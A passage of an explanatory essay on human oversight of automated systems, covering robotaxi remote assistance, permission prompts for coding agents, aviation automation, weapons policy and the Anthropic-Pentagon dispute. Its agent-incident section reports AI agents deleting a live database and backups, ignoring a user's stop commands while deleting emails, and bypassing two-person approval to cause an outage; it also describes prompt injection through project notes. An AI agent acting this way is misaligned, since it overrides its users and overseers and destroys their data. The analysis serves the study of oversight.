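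The machine must also be given less authority when its performance falls, but operators may not notice the fall. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that could become 5 or 10 percentage points less reliable without warning. They were less likely to report small drops if the aid had started at 90 per cent reliability than if it had started at 75 per cent. The port would do better to place a dummy under the load from time to time and count how often the machine fails to detect it.

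### The price of caution

Leaving a decision to people also leads to more deaths if they are worse at it than the machine. In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared two policies across 500 scenarios of how driverless cars might be introduced, spread and improve. One policy allowed the cars on sale when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other delayed them until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million extra. Much of the difference arises because cars that enter service earlier also improve earlier.

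This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, and it doesn't rely on a single forecast, because Kalra and Groves looked for a policy that did well across many possible futures. But both policies depend on knowing how safe the cars are when they go on sale, and demonstrating a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take several times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20 per cent reduction.

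The argument has become more heated as Waymo has expanded. Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026) says that politicians who slow driverless cars have "blood on their hands", and cites a 92 per cent reduction in injury claims. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman replies that Waymo would need to drive about a billion miles before anyone knew its effect on deaths. His objection does little to weaken the evidence on injuries.

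Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that robotaxis save lives only if they replace more dangerous travel. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, although Waymo had begun operating there in between. Robotaxis probably do too little of the city's driving for these totals to show an effect either way. Streetsblog's more serious concern is that robotaxis draw people from public transport, which it describes as 95 per cent safer than cars. Suppose a robotaxi has a fifth of the risk per mile of a human-driven car, and public transport a twentieth. Robotaxis would then reduce harm if at least one in six of their miles replaced human driving and the rest replaced public transport. Empty miles and trips that nobody would otherwise have made would raise the share of human driving they would need to replace.

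Caution is hardest to justify when no evidence could end it. Reason describes a proposal by a New York state senator, Luis Sepulveda, to require a human driver at the wheel of every vehicle for hire, mainly to protect drivers' jobs. A city could weigh those jobs in its decision. But under a permanent requirement, it would have to keep paying for human drivers, and perhaps accept more injuries, however good the machine's record became.

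## People consulted only when the machine asks

Nobody continuously watches a Waymo taxi as it drives. When its software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a question to a remote worker, who answers and moves on to another car. People are bad at long, uneventful monitoring, and this arrangement spares them from it, but it works only if the software detects when it needs help.

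The industry calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, does not allow remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

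### A request, step by step

In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explained how its taxis request human help. Suppose a taxi comes up behind a van blocking most of a narrow street.

1. The software detects an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
2. A scheduling system passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Others ask for a path round an obstacle.
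3. The agent studies the scene. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see what the car plans to do.
4. The agent answers the question or suggests a path.
5. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors now show, and follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.
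6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

A Waymo car's exchange with a human agent takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car stays in control throughout, and Waymo says the car settles the great majority of its questions itself before an agent answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The median one-way delay in sending information that day was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

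The longer delay in reaching an agent in the Philippines is probably a minor risk when the agent only gives advice, though Senator Markey's staff regard it as a serious one. A signal's round trip to the Philippines takes about 0.2 seconds longer than one within the United States, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels less than three metres in that time. If the agent needs ten seconds to look and answer, the car could travel 134 metres. The extra delay would matter much more if the agent were steering.

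Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and none would say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its cars, though it did say that requests per mile had fallen over time. Motional disclosed only what its cars need help with. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026.

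### The wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus loading pupils on the other side of the road. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB. After one more car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

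The car had stopped in daylight and clear weather, registered uncertainty and sent the agent a sensible question. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered wrongly. Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated pictures. Both seem unlikely, because the agent worked in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly hide the bus's signals, which stay on for the whole stop. Perhaps the passing cars made it look as if the bus had finished loading.

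All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. They can keep this promise more easily when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check the path for cyclists with its own sensors. When an agent says that a bus's signals are off, the car relies on the agent for a fact it could not establish itself.

The car could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose agents get such questions wrong 2 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the car's. If the car had put the chance of active signals at 50 per cent, a "no" should reduce it to 2 per cent. If it had started at 95 per cent, a "no" should reduce it only to 28 per cent. The car should then wait or ask a second agent, because waiting behind a bus usually takes a minute or so and a mistake could kill a child.

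### How many machines one person can help

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate "fan-out". It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it as a measure of autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working well again. The usual formula is

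fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it works alone, the operator can help nine other robots for one minute each, so the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The "+ 1" counts the robot the operator is currently helping, as *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) explains for a similar formula.

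Waymo had about 43 cars for each agent on duty. If an agent spent 30 seconds on each request, the formula implies that cars across the whole fleet, including parked ones, would have to average at least 21 minutes (42 × 30 seconds) between requests that an agent had to answer. The true interval is probably much longer, because Waymo needs spare agents for busy periods. Under the 30-second assumption, the calculation gives a rough upper limit on how often cars need an agent's answer, a figure the companies would not disclose.

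The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time and that the operator can start helping immediately. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) describe an extension for drones that includes the time a drone waits in a queue and the time the operator needs to understand a new situation. If each of these added 30 seconds in the warehouse, every robot would be out of action for two minutes instead of one, and fan-out would fall to 9/2 + 1, or 5.5.

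Experiments suggest that the number of robots one person can manage varies with the task. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how to measure this limit. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people directed simulated robots in a search, and adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns. The order in which an operator answers requests also matters. In the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster under a different scheduling rule than when the operator answered requests in order of arrival. The largest manageable team in those simulations was never smaller than the fan-out formula predicted, so the formula does not always overestimate the limit. However, it fails badly when many machines need help for the same reason.

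Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs 30 seconds of an agent's time once an hour, at random moments. On average, 25 of the 70 agents would be busy, and the number would rarely exceed 40, so almost every car would get an agent immediately. But if 1,500 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait almost 11 minutes, because 70 agents can answer only 140 requests a minute. That car might then have to ask again at the next junction.

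### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came faster than agents could answer them, and some cars held up already congested streets.

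More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But like some of the safeguards Perrow described, they created a new danger, because the fleet had grown and the cars all needed the same confirmation at once.

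Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, but the software also determines what a car does while it waits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car meets the definition of Level 4 if, while waiting, it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it just pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 might fit better.

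Smith also noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. An agent who answered requests in order of arrival might help a car that was still blocked, when helping the car in front would have freed both. He suspects that companies often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive, which would make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

Waymo has since added a way to rank operational problems by urgency and begun giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Telling the cars that a district has lost power can replace thousands of separate questions, but they will also ask less often at the few junctions where asking was justified. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes that robots decide whether to join the queue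 for human help by taking into account the consequences of failing without it.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more of them or takes some taxis out of service. Running fewer taxis limits the backlog whatever the cause, but only if the company acts before the cars get stuck.

### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla's remote staff can also drive its robotaxis. In its letter to Markey, the company described this as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

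Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, each while a remote operator was driving. Both cars had a safety monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025 the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 an operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. According to the German report *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026), Tesla named a remote operator as the cause of a crash for the first time in July 2026, after a minor collision with a tree stump. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a Tesla critic writing as Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports.

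Nobody outside Tesla knows how many remote manoeuvres ended safely, so these cases do not give a crash rate. The objects did not move, so slow reactions are a less likely explanation than a poor view or a poor sense of the car's position. A person who takes over a car from another building has had little time to build situation awareness and does not feel the car move. Tesla's speed limit reduces the harm from all such mistakes.

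### California's rules for remote staff

After the power cut, Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how companies use remote staff. California's April 2026 rules partly do this. Zhou explains in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026) that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Every car needs a two-way voice link to a remote person. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Companies had until 1 July to comply.

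These rules address real failures. During the power cut, Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to city officials. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, and none of the provisions Zhou describes limits how long a car's request for help may go unanswered. The trouble in December began with such waits. California also requires training for remote staff. Zoox says it follows these requirements, and Nuro says the state's DMV reviews its California staff and adds them to its permits. The United States has no federal standards for this work, but Markey planned a bill to set them for staff location and qualifications, communication delays, and reporting.

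### Permission prompts in software

Software agents also stop to consult people, usually to ask for permission. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, asks by default before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away.

People soon get used to saying yes. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. That figure does not prove carelessness, because most of the actions may be fine. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment described in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid developers who took part did not know what the researchers were testing. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly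 dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused.

According to the same article, auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. If developers like these had then reviewed the remaining 11 per cent and refused the same share as before, they would have stopped only about another 1.5 per cent of the dangerous commands, and 9.5 per cent would still have got through. Paid testers may take less care than people whose own data are at risk, but even reviewers who caught many more dangerous commands than these testers did would still catch far fewer than the classifier.

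In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but he worries about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads. For example, a project's notes might tell the agent to download a file before running its tests, and the file might steal data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

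### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who have used it about 750 times do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each step.

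This reading is reasonable, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many harmful actions users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, which may have little to do with danger. They also have to be watching to interrupt. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long.

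Some actions are over before anyone can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents in which interactions between people and AI agents went wrong. In one, a programming agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a user saw an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down.

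Wang and colleagues also found that approval steps can fail for several reasons other than habit. The agent may skip the step, or the system may not require approval for the action that matters. An agent can also inherit a person's authority. Amazon's Kiro agent received an engineer's access rights when it was assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

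### Permissions based on harm and reversibility

A developer can reduce the number of prompts by requiring approval only where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. For a programming agent, the permissions might look like this.

| Action | If it is a mistake | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has saved earlier versions | Someone restores the old version | Act without asking |
| Install software from an unknown source | It may steal data before anyone notices | Ask, or run it on an isolated machine |
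| Email a customer | Nobody can recall the message | Ask |
| Delete a live database | The company may lose its records | No access |

Anthropic's data suggest that asking people to approve only irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents, Claude judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions in a day would produce about four prompts, few enough for a person to read properly. The classification will contain errors, and some reversible actions, such as switching off a hospital's booking system for an hour, should also prompt a person for approval.

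The last row of the table uses a technical limit because an instruction is weaker, as the Replit database deletion showed. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against other requests. An agent without the database password cannot log in and delete the database, even if its reasoning fails.

Somebody has to know what each permission allows. The agent that deleted a database in nine seconds used an access token that the company had issued for managing web addresses, but the token could also delete live data. Wang and colleagues treat reversibility as a matter of what an agent is allowed to do, because backups cannot reverse a deletion if the agent can erase them with the same token.

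### What the machine must know about its limits

A classifier or a fixed permission can stop an agent even when the agent's confidence is high. But a car or agent that decides when to ask must detect that it is about to make a mistake, early enough for a person to respond. It therefore needs discrimination, in Rabanser and colleagues' sense, as well as calibration.

Suppose a fleet's cars would make 1,000 serious mistakes a year without remote help. They request help before 800 of them. Answers arrive in time in 95 per cent of those cases, and 98 per cent of the timely answers are correct, so remote staff prevent about 745 mistakes. Of the 255 that remain, 200 happen because the car never requested help, 40 because the answer came too late, and 15 because it was wrong. Staff who always answered correctly would prevent only the last 15. Measures that don't depend on the car detecting its own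 uncertainty, such as lower speeds or a separate sensor, would help with the 200.

If the company made the cars ask more readily, agents would get more requests, most of them about situations the car could have handled. That leads to queues like those in San Francisco and may also lead to hasty answers, as with permission prompts. An agent who has confirmed a thousand harmless junctions is badly prepared for one where a fire engine is coming through.

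Programming agents show some ability to judge when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. To find out, researchers would need to compare its questions with the mistakes it made without asking.

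The same comparison would help with robotaxis. Waymo is partly right that the number of requests alone does not show how well its cars drive, because a car that makes few requests may be very capable or overconfident. Outsiders could begin to tell which if companies published both the number of requests and the number of serious mistakes their cars made without requesting help.

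## Who has the final say in aircraft, cars and weapons

Companies that run robotaxis or software agents mostly decide for themselves when a person can overrule the machine. Governments also set rules about this for aircraft, weapons and, increasingly, cars, and accident investigators have studied the results for decades. Most of the machines they studied follow written rules and contain no learned components, so the cases are evidence about who should have authority but provide little evidence about learned behaviour.

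### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airbus and Boeing build nearly all the large passenger aircraft in the Western world, and they disagree about whether a pilot may exceed an aircraft's limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Airbus's limits as hard. Computers keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads it can safely bear, whatever the pilot does with the stick. Boeing's limits are soft, so the aircraft warns a pilot who approaches one, but a pilot who insists can go past it.

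Each approach suits a different emergency. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull an Airbus's stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the computers consider safe. A Boeing pilot has to find that limit by feel, but could overstress the aircraft if nothing else would clear the mountain. Hard limits also depend on accurate data. In 2008 the computers of a Qantas A330 received false readings suggesting that the wings were about to stall, and pushed the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

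Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently and pilots know what to expect. Both companies' good safety records support this. But airliners crash too rarely, and for too many reasons, for the records to show a modest difference between the approaches.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and the hard limit that normally prevents a stall both switched off. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

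The crew had full authority and, at first, plenty of height. Reliable speed readings returned within about a minute, but the pilots never understood that the aircraft had stalled. Kahn and colleagues describe a flurry of alerts that made this very hard to recognise. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The two pilots' sticks do not move together, so the second pilot could not feel that the first was still pulling back.

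Engineers already knew about this kind of sensor failure, and other crews had recovered from it. The hard limits may have made the crew's mistake more likely, because a pilot who has always been able to pull back without stalling gets little practice at avoiding a stall. After the crash, some people worried that Airbus's protection had gone too far and was weakening pilots' skills. Regulators later required more training in recovering from stalls.

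### The 737 MAX

Boeing departed from its own tradition with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could lower the nose without the pilot's agreement. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wings and the airflow. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for about nine seconds. The pilots could raise it with a switch, but MCAS would push it down again five seconds after they released the switch. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

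The pilots formally still had the final say, because they could cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that they would respond to an unwanted movement within about four seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite the NTSB's finding that the crews of these two flights, and of a third that landed safely, responded in different ways that did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement alone, without the false stall warning and other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

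The crews faced other obstacles. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled this feature for MCAS. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but at their speed they could not turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and acts only once per event. It also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. This last change offers the best protection against unforeseen faults, because it limits what MCAS can do, regardless of what triggers it.

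### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Flying a working aircraft into the ground is the most common cause of losses and deaths in fighter aircraft, according to AFRL, the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last instant before a crash becomes unavoidable, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Asia Times reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe height. It works without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

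The designers put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. They accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering with ordinary flying. Acting at the last instant helps to avoid this interference. If a jet is descending at 200 metres per second and its pilot needs two seconds to react to a warning, the warning must sound 400 metres above the point where an automatic pull-up could begin. A pilot who flew low on purpose would therefore hear it constantly.

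In tests that ended in 2010, Auto-GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, Air Combat Command reports. By the formula for miles without a crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in the conditions tested was no higher than about one in 560 pull-ups. By 2016 the Air Force had fitted the system to more than 600 F-16s, and it had saved four pilots. One of them was unconscious, as Jackman (2016) describes in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, so no warning could have saved that pilot. A later, undated count from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved. These counts leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent.

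Both MCAS and Auto GCAS move the aircraft without the pilot's approval. But a needless pull-up by Auto GCAS usually delays a pilot by only a few seconds, whereas MCAS can kill everyone on board by pushing the nose down near the ground. Pilots also know about Auto GCAS, and it gives control back to them.

### Rules for cockpits and cars

European rules for large airliners require manufacturers to design cockpit equipment so that crews can manage the errors they are likely to make with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has sorted AI into three levels, largely by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who keeps full authority. At Level 2, the two work as a team, with the person directing or supervising. At Level 3, the AI decides and acts, and the person has limited authority or none. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only machine learning at the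 first two levels. It asks developers to consider, among other things, whether the AI's explanations suit the crew's task.

In cars, UN Regulation 157 lets the driver of a Level 3 system stop watching the road on a motorway at up to 130 kilometres per hour. After prompting the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds is ample for most drivers, but in one experiment in Zhang and colleagues' review, drivers took almost 20 seconds on average. The rule therefore sensibly requires the car to stop even if nobody responds. The driver can take over at any time by steering or braking, but the car may weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. This exception resembles Airbus's hard limits.

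Drivers get much less preparation than pilots do for having the final say. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its controls might not prevent misuse of Autosteer, its automatic steering. The recall's software update added alerts and could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues point out that the update came with a written summary that owners could ignore, and no training or test.

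Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to let the people overseeing it understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. It also requires developers to make those people aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since some drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment hit an object even though the researchers had warned them about the car's limits. The original text applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

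Article 14, Europe's best-known rule on human oversight, has only an indirect effect on certified aircraft and approved cars, which have their own regulators. The Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, so Article 14 has no effect on weapons.

### Patriot and Aegis

The U.S. Army's Patriot and the U.S. Navy's Aegis both detect incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them without human input. Both also have modes in which a person identifies each target and decides whether to fire. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use these similar systems.

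Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a target the system had misidentified.

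A British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The aircraft did not respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic because some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had the authority to hold fire, but almost all their information came from the machine, and the Army had trained them to act quickly.

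The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each target, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. But the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis ship. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew failed to recognise this under extreme stress. Ding discusses a reconstruction in which the track number was reassigned, which would make the machine partly responsible.

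A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the identification equipment might be faulty, but also told them that if time was short and they got no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that distrusts the equipment may therefore still do what an automatic system would have done when time is short. One or two notorious accidents in each service are too few to show which approach is safer, particularly since the Army set Patriot's default with ballistic missiles in mind.

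### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where to send a weapon and what it may attack, although the situation could change before it arrives.

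The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons. One exemption covers human-supervised defences against attacks that come too fast for a person to decide on each response, a description that fits Patriot and Aegis. The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Which weapons the policy covers matters a great deal, but Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

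In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The latest version known to be public dates from January 2023 and is listed in *DoW Issuances*, from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that new targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Monitoring an action gives people less control than approving it, especially when the machine rarely fails.

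Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer. That phrase has no agreed definition, although it sounds stricter. A useful definition would have to specify how long a person has to decide, what they can check independently, and whether they can stop the weapon after launch.

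In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that people should stay in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. They fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that only people can infer intent on a street full of civilians. His own case shows that people also make mistakes, even when every source agrees. His argument best supports keeping machines as advisers until someone has compared their errors with soldiers' errors in the same conditions.

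### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who could set these limits. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and talks collapsed in February.

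Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, quotes a source close to the company who warned that AI behaves unpredictably in novel situations, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation. A low error rate in familiar tests would not address this concern, which is about unforeseen kinds of failure. Amodei also said operational decisions belong to the military, according to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*.

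The Pentagon's spokesman denied any interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department objected to letting a supplier decide what it could do. In a court filing quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*, the government said Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if the company felt the military had crossed its "red lines". A senior official, Emil Michael, later complained that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits go well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

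The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

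Neither ruling settles whether current models are reliable enough for such weapons. Anthropic knows its model well but knows less about the weapons and how soldiers would use them, while the Pentagon knows more about the weapons and their use than about the model. A test that both sides accepted could narrow the technical disagreement, but it would not decide who should have authority. The limits themselves may not have been the only cause of the dispute, since OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

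The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. A sudden shutdown could cost lives, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault would then need the government to act, so the government has to monitor these systems itself. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that congressional auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects in use.

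### Time, information and reversibility

A person has real control if they have enough time to decide, some information that does not come from the machine, and a working way to stop it.

| Case | Time to act | What the person did not know | What the machine lacked | Could a mistake be undone? |
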